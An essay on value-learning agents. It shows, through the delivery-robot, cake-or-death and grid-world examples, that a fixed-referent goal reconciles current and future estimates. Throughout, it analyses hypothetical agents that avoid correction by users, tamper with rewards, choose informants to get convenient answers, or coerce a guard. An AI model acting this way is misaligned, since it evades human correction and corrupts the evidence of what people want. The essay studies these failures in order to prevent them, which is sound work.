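# Does Defining an AI's Goal as a Fixed Computation Settle Whether It Should Act on Its Current or Its Future Estimate?

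## An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal

A value learner is an artificial agent that is uncertain which goal is correct and gathers evidence about it while acting. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and it responds to the problem that nobody knows how to write those wants down in full. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed agents that start without knowing the right goal, learn it and pursue it, provided their designers can specify what counts as evidence about it.

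An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal can foresee that carrying out a plan will change its estimate of that goal, for instance because the plan involves meeting someone who knows better. It can judge the plan by its current estimate or by the one it will have afterwards, and the two judgments may differ. If it uses its current estimate, it may avoid people who would correct it, and if it uses its future estimate, it may try to influence what it will come to believe. According to one proposal, the agent doesn't have to choose between them if its goal is defined as the output of a fixed computation.

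### Utility, probability and evidence

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it needs probabilities as well. The expected utility of an action a is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given a:

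EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose a courier values an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 2. Taking the motorway gives a 90% chance of arriving on time, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, which beats taking a back road that is certain to yield 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in choosing means to ends one already has.

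The theory treats the agent's goals as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, object that real agents are often unsure of their own values, and ask when an agent should treat its current utility function as authoritative and when it should stop to refine it. They prove that stopping to refine has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. Their agent adds detail to commitments it already endorses, whereas the right answer for Dewey's value learner may be one it has so far considered very unlikely.

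Learning, for most of this literature, means following Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and moves to a posterior, the probability it gives the hypothesis afterwards. For a candidate goal G and an observation e,

P(G | e) = P(e | G) × P(G) / P(e)

Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to the hypothesis that a parcel belongs at the customer's home and 40% to the office. It then learns that the parcel contains printer toner. To use this fact it needs an evidence model, which is an assumption about how likely each observation is under each candidate goal. If it assumes that 30% of parcels for offices and 10% of parcels for homes contain toner, the office hypothesis now has weight 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the home hypothesis 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The posterior probability of the office is therefore 0.12 / 0.18, or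 two thirds. An evidence model with a different ratio between the two toner percentages would have given a different posterior.

A value learner does this with whole utility functions as its hypotheses. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares it to a person who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying to find out more. The notes also contrast it with a reinforcement learner, an agent trained with rewards. If the owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly", a reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, even if it has to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, so it gains nothing from such a trick, which would make the word less reliable evidence.

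### Goals given by description

The hidden goal must be specified somehow, or the clues would not be evidence of anything. Usually the specification is a description. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and that phrase refers to box B whatever Fred believes. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

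A description can also pick out the result of a calculation. "The thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 7" names one digit, and someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term logical uncertainty for doubt about what a fully specified computation returns, when the doubt exists because nobody has run it. An agent's designers could define its goal as "whatever this computation returns" and choose a computation far too large to run, so that the agent has to estimate the result from indirect evidence. One scheme in *Superintelligence 21*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines the goal as the value function that a particular simulated human would report after being given enormous computing power and the ability to create virtual copies of himself. The simulated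 human is also defined mathematically, as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real human.

The best-known goal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed as the goal for a very powerful and benevolent AI. "Volition" is his word for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating it means working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on wishes on which the extrapolated people largely agree. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the alignment wiki Arbital, the AI should keep people from being made into paperclips if nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but should not interfere with their pizza toppings if they would never agree on them.

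Part of the appeal is that people can agree on a question while disagreeing about the answer. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be satisfied with a figure halfway between, but both could accept an AI that estimates the mass from the experimental evidence using the rules of probability. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to give people who disagree about morality a goal for the AI that they can accept in the same way.

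This description is a long way from being a program. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition "something complicated", and the Arbital page advises against making it the target of anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. The description matters here because of its form. It is meant to pick out a goal even though neither the agent nor the people who build it know what that goal is.

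### The delivery robot

In an article on Arbital, Christiano described a problem that arises when an agent acts while still learning its goal. His example is a robot that has to deliver an item from a shop. From what it has seen of the user, the robot is 60% confident that the item should go to the user's home and 40% confident that it should go to the office. Delivery to the right place is worth 1, delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and nothing else counts. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where he is having lunch. If he sees the robot heading for the wrong address, he can tell it so, and the robot can infer the right one.

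One would hope that the robot goes past the restaurant. Whether it does depends on how it scores its plans. Call its probabilities over candidate goals at the moment of choosing its current estimate, and the probabilities it will hold after carrying out some or all of the plan its future estimate. If h stands for a complete course of events, including everything the robot does and observes, there are two rules it might use:

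Current estimate: score(plan) = Σ P(h | plan) × [Σ P(U) × U(h)]

Future estimate: score(plan) = Σ P(h | plan) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The outer sum runs over courses of events, and the inner sum runs over candidate utility functions. The rules differ only in the weights inside the brackets. The current-estimate rule uses the robot's present probabilities, while the future-estimate rule uses its updated ones.

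Suppose the robot scores its plans by its current estimate, which values a home delivery at 0.6 and an office delivery at 0.4. If it avoids the user, it delivers to the home and scores 0.6. If it meets the user, there is a 60% chance that it ends up at the home and a 40% chance that he redirects it to the office, so the expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Avoiding the user scores higher, and the robot should accept any detour that lowers its score by less than 0.08. This calculation keeps the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout, even for the case where the user has just said "office". A cruder robot that maximises only its single likeliest hypothesis does even worse. It values a home delivery at 1 and an office delivery at 0, so meeting the user is worth only 0.6 to it, and it would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid the meeting.

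By the ordinary standards of decision theory, it is odd for the robot to take a detour to avoid being told something. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. As London and Mohseni note, this result holds when the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the facts it is unsure about. Making the robot ignore what the user says would not help. It would carry on to the house while he protested, and if he might switch it off, it would still take the detour. Christiano also considers a robot that overlooks the fact that its values may change. This robot has no motive to avoid the user, but it will not seek him out either, and one can construct cases in which it goes round in circles and never delivers anything.

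If the robot uses its future estimate instead, meeting the user scores 1, because it will then know where the item belongs and take it there, whichever address he names. Avoiding him still scores 0.6. So the robot goes to find the user, and this looks like the sensible rule. It is also Dewey's rule as Christiano describes it, in which the agent judges by its posterior over utility functions given all of its interactions, including future ones.

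This no longer holds if the story changes slightly, as in the following variant, which is constructed for illustration and is not Christiano's. The user is out of reach, but the robot may ask one member of his family where the item belongs, and its program treats whatever that person says as settling the matter. The robot knows the family well enough to predict that the user's wife will say "home" and his brother will say "office". The house is a little further away, which lowers the score for delivering there by 0.1. If the robot asks the wife, it will become certain that the item belongs at the house and will score 0.9 for delivering it there. If it asks the brother, it will become certain about the office and will score a full 1, so it asks the brother. The robot initially thought the house more likely and could predict the brother's answer, yet it now takes the item to the office with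 complete confidence. It has stopped using words as clues. Its program makes the answer itself determine where the item belongs, so the robot chooses whom to ask by which answer will lead to the higher score.

Armstrong (2015) named this failure in *Motivated Value Selection*. An agent that can influence how it acquires its values has a motive to pick convenient ones. More generally, tampering is acting to change what one will come to count as the goal, usually towards something easier to achieve. Lock-in is the opposite fault, acting to keep one's estimate or definition of the goal from being changed, as the robot does when it skirts the restaurant.

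A single toy world can produce both an incentive to tamper with rewards and an incentive to avoid correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will actually receive steps on the tiles until both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps gathering rocks. These agents hold one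 reward function at a time, whereas a value learner would hold probabilities over many, but the incentives are the same.

Nobody would want either robot. People build a learning agent because they expect its early guesses to be wrong, so lock-in defeats the purpose just when learning would help. It also makes the user an obstacle to the agent's current goal. Tampering is harder to notice from outside, because the agent still asks its question, accepts the answer and acts on it, much as a well-behaved learner would, even though the exchange no longer carries any information about what the user wants.

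Engineers deliberately adopt the current-estimate rule to deter reward tampering. For example, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a learner that does not learn from an experience if the behaviour it would pick up looks worse by its current values. They concede that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences, which is another form of lock-in.

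Perhaps the trouble lies in how the family robot's designers specified its goal, and not in the choice between estimates at all. Stuart Armstrong and Christiano argued over this in an online exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works out a person's goals from that person's behaviour while the two act together.) Armstrong wrote the delivery robot's goal as

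w = I_u × u + I_v × v

where u rewards delivery to the home, v rewards delivery to the office, and I_u and I_v are switches, one of which equals 1 and the other 0. Everything then hangs on what sets the switches. If I_u equals 1 whenever "the human says home delivery, if asked", and the trip to the office takes more energy, the robot will force the human to say "home delivery" if it can. Christiano answered that one would have to go out of one's way to build such a thing. In the models that people would naturally write down, the person has preferences that were already fixed before the robot did anything, and the person's words are effects of those preferences. Armstrong's reply was that he had yet to see a decent model of that sort.

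Christiano's Arbital article outlines the fixed-referent proposal, along with a different remedy based on the user's opinion of the robot's conduct. The fixed-referent proposal builds his position in this exchange into the definition of the goal. The designers define the goal as the output of a computation that nothing the agent does can change (the fixed referent), and they give the agent calibrated beliefs about that output, so that 70% of the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. Its current and future estimates then both concern this output, and the future one is better informed. The proposal's central claim is that the two estimates, properly calculated, give every plan the same score.

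## Why a fixed referent makes the two estimates agree

### From Dewey's formula to Bostrom's envelope

Dewey's value learner uses the future-estimate rule, so it judges each history, or complete course of events, by the probabilities it would hold at the end of that history. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, points out that the rule involves less change than it seems to. If Σ_U stands for a sum over candidate utility functions, the part of the rule that does the learning is

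V(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

and it depends on nothing but the history h. Once the designers have decided how each history bears on the probabilities, V is an ordinary utility function over histories, and the agent keeps it from start to finish.

A fixed referent is enough to remove one source of conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves. Partway through a plan, the agent drops the histories that can no longer happen and maximises V over the rest, as its earlier self would have wanted. An agent that uses the current-estimate rule changes its weights whenever its beliefs change. Its earlier and later selves therefore maximise different functions, and the earlier one may have a reason to interfere with the later one.

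The commentary's example is a drone with a sandwich to deliver. The drone thinks the customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and with a little effort it can find out which. If it scores by its current estimate, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so it won't make the effort. At even odds, scoring this way removes the drone's reason to avoid correction, but also any reason to seek information.

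A fixed V doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because behaviour also depends on where the probabilities P(U | h) come from. The robot that chose which relative to ask had a fixed V, but its designers gave probability 1 to whatever address the relative named, so V was highest for histories in which the brother said "office". The robot was consistent over time, but it planned to tamper from the start.

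Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the probabilities something to be about. It has the same form as a formula in an article on "value loading" credited to Dewey:

score(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_U P(C(U) | w) × U(w)

Here a is an action, e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, and C(U) is the statement that U is the correct utility function. A world differs from a history in that it includes facts the agent never observes. The value criterion is Bostrom's term for whatever makes a utility function correct. To score an action, his agent works out how likely each world is if it takes that action. For each world, it then works out how likely each utility function is to meet the criterion and how much utility that function assigns to the world. It multiplies these three figures together and adds up the results. Bostrom doesn't expect anyone to run the full calculation,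 which he calls "wildly computationally intractable" (quoted in Petersen 2020, *Machines learning values*).

The value criterion can be very simple. Suppose someone describes some values on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds an agent whose only goal is to realise whatever values the sheet describes. The agent hasn't read the sheet, but it knows enough about people and what they write to judge that the sheet is more likely to mention reducing suffering than covering lakes with plastic bags. Whatever the values are, the agent will almost certainly serve them better once it knows them, so it has a strong reason to find out. As Petersen remarks, it also has little reason to harm people in the meantime, because doing so would probably violate the values on the sheet.

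When this agent opens the envelope, its goal stays the same. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". For this to hold, "the envelope" must mean the sheet as it was at a particular time. Otherwise, the agent could swap in a sheet with values that are easier to satisfy.

### The derivation

Christiano's article on Arbital describes the kind of probabilities that such an agent needs. He suggests choosing one joint distribution over the user's utility function and the robot's observations, so that the question of what is valuable becomes an ordinary empirical question. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of a utility function U and a history h. Let π stand for a policy, which is a plan that covers every observation the agent might make. The future-estimate score of π is

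(1) Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The history already records everything the agent did, so knowing which policy produced it adds no further information about U. P(h | π) × P(U | h) is therefore the probability of getting that history and that utility function together:

(2) Σ_h Σ_U P(U, h | π) × U(h)

The same joint probability can be split the other way, starting with the utility function:

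(3) Σ_U P(U | π) × Σ_h P(h | U, π) × U(h)

Finally, suppose that the choice of policy makes no difference to the probability of any utility function, so that P(U | π) = P(U). The inner sum is the utility that the agent can expect by the standard of U if U is correct, so (3) becomes

(4) Σ_U P(U) × E[U(h) | U, π]

This is a score by the current estimate. For each candidate goal, the agent works out how well the policy would do by that goal if it were the right one, then weights the results by its current probabilities. Since (4) equals (1), the two estimates give every policy the same score, and the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

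Only the last step uses the fixed referent; the earlier steps are rearrangement. An agent that knows its goal is the output of a computation that nothing can change has no reason to consider any output more likely under one policy than under another.

A policy could still shift P(U | π) without influencing U, by being evidence about it. A reader of Dewey's value-loading article noticed that its formula resembles evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what it would be evidence of. The reader imagined a disease that leaves people unable to punch themselves in the face. An evidential agent would want to punch itself, because that would show it didn't have the disease. In the same way, a value learner might favour an action because choosing it would be evidence that an easy goal was correct. The last step therefore works only if the agent regards its choice of policy as neither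 a cause of the computation's output nor evidence about it.

None of the steps requires the agent's probabilities to be accurate. If the delivery robot were convinced that users always lie about addresses, its two estimates would still agree, but it would deliver to the wrong place. The proposal requires calibrated beliefs so that the shared score is related to how plans turn out.

The delivery robot example shows how (4) differs from the rule that made the robot avoid its user. The item belongs at the home with probability 0.6 and at the office with probability 0.4. A robot that meets the user scores 1 in either case, because it ends up at the home if the item belongs there and the user redirects it if the item belongs at the office. Meeting him is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, while avoiding him is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The future-estimate rule gave the same two values.

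The robot that took the detour valued the meeting at only 0.52. It also used its present probabilities, but it combined them like this:

Σ_U P(U) × Σ_h P(h | π) × U(h)

The only change from (4) is that P(h | U, π) has become P(h | π), so the history no longer depends on which goal is correct. In effect, the robot gives probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the case in which the item belongs at the home and the user sends it to the office, and another 0.24 to the reverse. It expects to obey the user, but it also expects his words to be unrelated to what he wants. If users' words really were unrelated to what they want, 0.52 would be the correct score and it would be sensible to avoid them. So lock-in comes from dropping the correlation between the goal and the history, and using present probabilities is harmless as long as that correlation is kept. Christiano's article on Arbital makes the related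 point that the future-estimate rule turns back into the naive one if the agent conditions only on past observations.

Tampering comes from the other factor in (3), P(U | π). When a policy can change this factor, the agent can raise its score either by doing better by the standard of each candidate goal or by shifting probability towards goals that are easier to satisfy. The robot shifted probability when it asked the brother, since asking him raised the probability of the office to 1 and asking the wife would have lowered it to 0.

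Suppose instead that this robot's goal is a fixed fact about where the item belongs, with the original odds of 0.6 for the house and 0.4 for the office. The robot can predict what both relatives will say, and neither answer depends on where the item belongs, so hearing one gives it no evidence and the odds stay the same. Delivering to the house scores 0.6 minus 0.1 for the extra distance, or 0.5, and delivering to the office scores 0.4. The robot therefore goes to the house whichever relative it asks.

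### Cake or death

The example in Stuart Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!* produces both failures with the same small set of numbers. An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One assigns 1 for every cake the agent gives someone, and the other assigns 1 for every death it causes. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which utility function is correct. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer will tell it for certain.

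If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because these have an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake has only 0.5. If it does ask, it will do whatever the programmer says. Suppose that it drops the correlation and keeps both utility functions at half weight throughout. It then values the cake it would make after hearing "cake" at 0.5, and the three deaths it would cause after hearing "death" at 1.5. Asking scores

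0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

so the agent doesn't ask. With a fixed referent, it reasons that if cake is correct it will hear so and make a cake worth 1, and that if death is correct it will hear so and cause three deaths worth 3. Asking now scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent asks.

Armstrong traces the error to the value-loading formula, in which people had often mistakenly replaced P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a). The first is the probability that u is correct in a particular world, such as the one in which the programmer says "cake". The second is the probability given only the evidence so far and the action, and it equals 0.5 whatever the programmer says. Armstrong says the mistake is obvious in a toy model but easy to make elsewhere without noticing.

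Even with the corrected formula, the agent can have a reason to avoid or seek the programmer's answer. Suppose it has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its design lets it change its probabilities only when it hears an answer. If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its odds remain even and it can cause three deaths for an expected score of 1.5. So it avoids asking, much as people do when they want to be able to deny knowing something. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5. Armstrong notes that the agent would then give up some utility to get the answer.

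A fixed-referent agent can't preserve its ignorance in this way, and it gains nothing by avoiding the question. If the programmer's answer is good evidence about which utility function is correct, then foreseeing the answer is good evidence too, so the agent already believes "cake", makes a cake and scores 1 whether it asks or not. If the agent foresees the answer because this programmer says "cake" to everything, the answer is worthless as evidence, the odds stay even, and the agent expects 1.5 either way.

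The comments under the original post explain well why the two designs differ. One reader couldn't see the problem, since an agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" has surely learned that it lives in the world where cake is correct. The reply was that an agent that never asks is in a third world, where the programmer says nothing. The reader then realised that they had been using "world" differently. If a world specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose, it can be true that the programmer would say "cake" even if nobody asks him, and the problem seems to go away. A fixed referent has the same effect because it ties the goal to a fact that holds whether or not the agent asks.

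Armstrong's own remedy was a requirement on the agent's probabilities. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

In words, no action changes the expected probability that u is correct. Armstrong called this conservation of expected ethics, and he added a stronger version for statements that mix moral and factual claims. According to *Cake, or death!*, the basic version is equivalent to having a prior over utility functions that is well defined whatever the agent does, which the last step of the derivation assumes. Armstrong wrote that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies his requirements. The fixed-referent proposal is one possible answer, at least for the basic version. An agent satisfies that version if it updates a single joint distribution by Bayes' rule and its prior over goals is the same under every policy.

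### What a Bayesian agent can expect from evidence

Armstrong modelled this requirement on a fact about ordinary beliefs, which Yudkowsky named in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

so the probability that an agent expects to have after looking is, on average, the one it has already. When the delivery robot meets its user, its probability for the home will rise from 0.6 to 1 with probability 0.6, or fall to 0 with probability 0.4, and the average is still 0.6.

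Yudkowsky's example of people who broke this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, and her lack of fear as proof too. Before observing how she behaved, they could already be sure that they would become more confident of her guilt.

The result holds if H is the same proposition before and after, and if the agent updates by Bayes' rule on whatever it observes. Yudkowsky says that no strategy can lead someone to expect to become more confident in "a fixed proposition". The proposition "the brother's answer will be 'office'" is fixed. But different choices can make "the correct address, whatever my program counts as correct after I have asked someone" true in different ways, so the result does not apply to an agent with that kind of goal. The result also limits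 only the average of the agent's possible later estimates. The agent can still choose how much to learn, and asking about cake moves its probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar-sounding principle, called reflection. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes it as requiring agents to treat their future selves as experts, so that their confidence in a proposition now equals the confidence they expect to have later. Unlike conservation of expected evidence, which is a theorem of probability, reflection is a claim about how a rational agent should regard its later opinions, and it has many apparent counterexamples. Someone who expects to be drunk by midnight and sure then that she can drive home shouldn't be sure of it now. Reflection is reasonable for an agent that expects to update by Bayes' rule on true evidence, without forgetting anything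 or being damaged, and that will know its own probabilities. A value learner that expects someone to interfere with its memory shouldn't defer to its future estimate, even if its goal is fixed.

London and Mohseni assume a counterpart for values, the "refinement reflection principle", on which the value an agent gives an act now equals the value it expects to give the act after further reflection. They impose this as a condition of rationality, but for a value learner with a fixed referent, a version of it follows from the conservation of expected evidence. For example, the delivery robot now values a home delivery at 0.6. After it meets the user, it will value one at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, so the value it expects to give one is also 0.6. The robot's valuations of particular outcomes can change, but their expected change is zero.

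So far nothing gives the agent a positive reason to learn about its goal. The two estimates agree about every policy, including policies that involve learning nothing. The reason comes from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out Good's proof step by step. Suppose that an agent can choose an act a now, or first make one of several possible observations e_k and then choose. If EU(a | e_k) is the expected utility of a given e_k, the two options are worth

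choosing now: max_a Σ_k P(e_k) × EU(a | e_k)

looking first: Σ_k P(e_k) × max_a EU(a | e_k)

An agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover every possible observation, while one that looks first can pick the best act for each, so on average it does at least as well. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income and can either impose one tax regime everywhere or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second option yields at least as much income in each state, and so at least as much overall. In the cake example, choosing now is worth 1.5 and looking first is worth 2.

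*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a version of this result for an agent that doesn't know its reward function. In expectation, learning the true function before choosing a policy is at least as good as choosing the best policy for the average function. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves the general inequality and suggests phrasing it for AI alignment as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself", unlike the robot that went around the restaurant.

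Good's theorem has more conditions than the agreement between the two estimates:

- Looking must be free, and it must not affect anything that the success of the available acts depends on.
- The agent must expect to update by Bayes' rule and to maximise expected utility afterwards.
- The possible observations must form a partition, which means that the agent will make exactly one of them.
- The prior must be a proper probability distribution. London and Mohseni list failures for improper priors and for agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

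Philosophers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that, for agents that use a set of probability distributions, free information can have negative value if the agent has to act on what it learns, but not if it can still ignore it.

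The condition that looking mustn't affect anything important can easily fail for a value learner. Schwarz gives the example of someone who is about to read a crime novel for the suspense and can find out for free who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the book, so it's rational not to look. A robot buying its user a birthday present could face a similar choice. The user may have a favourite colour, but he may also want to be surprised, and asking would ruin the surprise, so the robot may be right not to ask. The derivation still applies, because U(h) covers the whole history, including the question. The current and future estimates therefore both include the loss and still agree.

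The partition condition also matters for the derivation. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers. In one version of their example, the glance lasts slightly longer when the hand is on an odd number, just long enough to read it exactly, but the viewer can't tell how long the glance lasted. If the number is odd, the viewer becomes certain that it is odd. If the number is even, two of the three remaining numbers are odd, so the viewer gives "odd" a probability of two thirds. Either way, the viewer's confidence in "odd" rises above the initial 50%, and the viewer knows in advance that it will.

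A bet on "odd" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, so someone who looks will buy it. After looking, the viewer will value the bet at 40 cents if the number is odd and at about 7 cents if it is even, which averages about 23 cents. Before looking, the viewer expects an average loss of 10 cents, because the bet is equally likely to gain 40 cents or lose 60. The hand's position is fixed and the viewer applies Bayes' rule to the evidence received, but the two estimates differ because the viewer can't tell which evidence that is.

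Some philosophers deny that this could happen, because they think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious when perception is inexact. In the derivation, h is an exact record of what the agent did and observed. The problem therefore doesn't arise for an agent that conditions on all of h, but it could arise for one that conditions on a rough impression of what it saw.

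### Petersen's objections

The philosopher Steve Petersen has two objections that bear on Bostrom's agent. One is that no system can learn a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A chess program such as AlphaZero learns to value its queen, but only because having a queen tends to help it win, so it will sacrifice the queen when that leads to victory. Petersen argues that learning always works like this, because to learn is to adjust something in response to a measure of error, which presupposes a standard. If an agent adjusts its supposedly final goal to meet some further standard, then that standard was its final goal all along. The real final goal of Bostrom's agent is therefore the value criterion.

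This argument seems correct, and the derivation doesn't conflict with it. V is the same function throughout, and only the agent's information about the criterion changes. The envelope agent never acquires a new final goal, and the proposal works because it doesn't need one. Petersen allows that such an agent learns its values in an important sense, since it starts with an opaque final goal and comes to understand it in more detail. His example is Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. One could say that Scrooge replaced the goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or that he wanted to be happy all along and changed his mind about how.

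The difference between the two descriptions of Scrooge still matters to a designer. For the envelope agent, there is a fact about what is written on the sheet before the agent begins to investigate. It isn't clear that "be happy" has such a definite content. Petersen draws on specificationism, the view that reasoning about final ends consists partly in filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. If there are several acceptable ways to fill one in, and the agent's own reflection decides between them, then there may be nothing for its present probabilities to be about. Its policy could affect which version it adopts, and P(U | π) would then vary with π. The objection therefore leaves the derivation intact, but designers must also find a criterion whose answer is fixed independently of how the agent looks for it. Petersen similarly complains that Bostrom's formula pushes much of the problem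 back a step.

Petersen's other objection is that a value learner will engage in "thinkful wishing", which means adjusting its desires to fit its beliefs. This is the reverse of wishful thinking. A person does it when he can't reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Bostrom's agent adjusts its utility function according to what it thinks the world is like. Petersen argues that this creates pressure towards utility functions that favour easily reached worlds, because the agent's plans then have higher expected utility. He cites Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who found that one value-learner design had an incentive to steer its evidence towards "a more easily satisfied utility function".

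Petersen is right when the policy can change P(U | π), and the agent that refused to ask about cake is an example of what he describes. Bostrom's formula doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict how P(C(U) | w) varies with what the agent does. The pressure disappears with a fixed referent and a single joint distribution. The agent may well end up believing that an easy goal is correct, but its choice of policy can't raise that goal's average probability, because histories that make the goal more likely must be balanced by others that make it less likely. Learning can raise the expected score only by helping the agent serve whichever goal is correct.

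Petersen also worries about ordinary wishful thinking. Even a very capable agent can't represent the world in every detail, so it has to learn which details to leave out, and it judges what is relevant by its goals. He thinks little separates simplifying the world to achieve a goal efficiently from simplifying it in a way that makes the goal look achieved. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an agent that sums over exact histories, and an agent with a simplified picture of the world can't do that.

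Petersen's own solution is an agent that aims for overall coherence among its beliefs and goals, any of which it can revise. If the grapes are out of reach, it might look for a way to get them, or it might come to want them less. He regards Bostrom's envelope agent as an example of the same kind of reasoning, but the two agents would treat the grapes differently. Suppose the envelope agent thinks the instruction on its sheet is probably "collect grapes", and then discovers that the grapes are out of reach. Unless the sheet's author was likely to have taken this into account, the discovery is no evidence about what is written on the sheet. The agent should still think its goal is probably to collect grapes, and expect to do badly at it.

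## How to tell whether a learning process can be steered

Suppose someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock. An agent can visit the rock in an hour, and it has to predict which side will be up an hour after that. It gives heads a probability of one half and plans to update on what it sees during the visit. If it could only look at the coin, it would be learning the answer, but it can also turn the coin over and so decide the answer itself. Its prior and update rule are the same in both cases. The example comes from *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post in which Stuart Armstrong introduced a paper on how to tell the two cases apart.

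The argument that the current and future estimates agree depends on the assumption that no policy changes the probability of any candidate goal, so designers need a way to check whether a learning procedure meets that condition. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes two tests, one stricter than the other. It considers an agent that has a single life in which to both learn its goal and pursue it, and does the two at the same time.

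### Histories, environments and learning processes

The agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. The sequence h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is a complete history. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. The paper calls the candidate goals "reward functions".

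A learning process is any rule that takes a complete history h and returns a probability ρ(U | h) for each candidate goal U. The designers stipulate these probabilities, which needn't follow from anything the agent believes about the world. The agent scores policies by its future estimate, which weights each candidate goal by ρ(U | h).

This definition includes processes that nobody would call learning. In Armstrong's post, an agent has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could write "death" on the ground and obey whatever is written there, which is clearly cheating. It could also investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, and then ask him. This fails too, though it seems careful. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would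 find death easier to supply. One more piece of evidence would commit it to cake, so it has a reason to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard and make him say "death".

The agent does learn something if it immediately asks a guard at random and obeys him. If he says "cake", then either he is truthful and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death. This rules out half the possibilities, so the agent has discovered a fact it didn't create, though it may well end up with the wrong goal.

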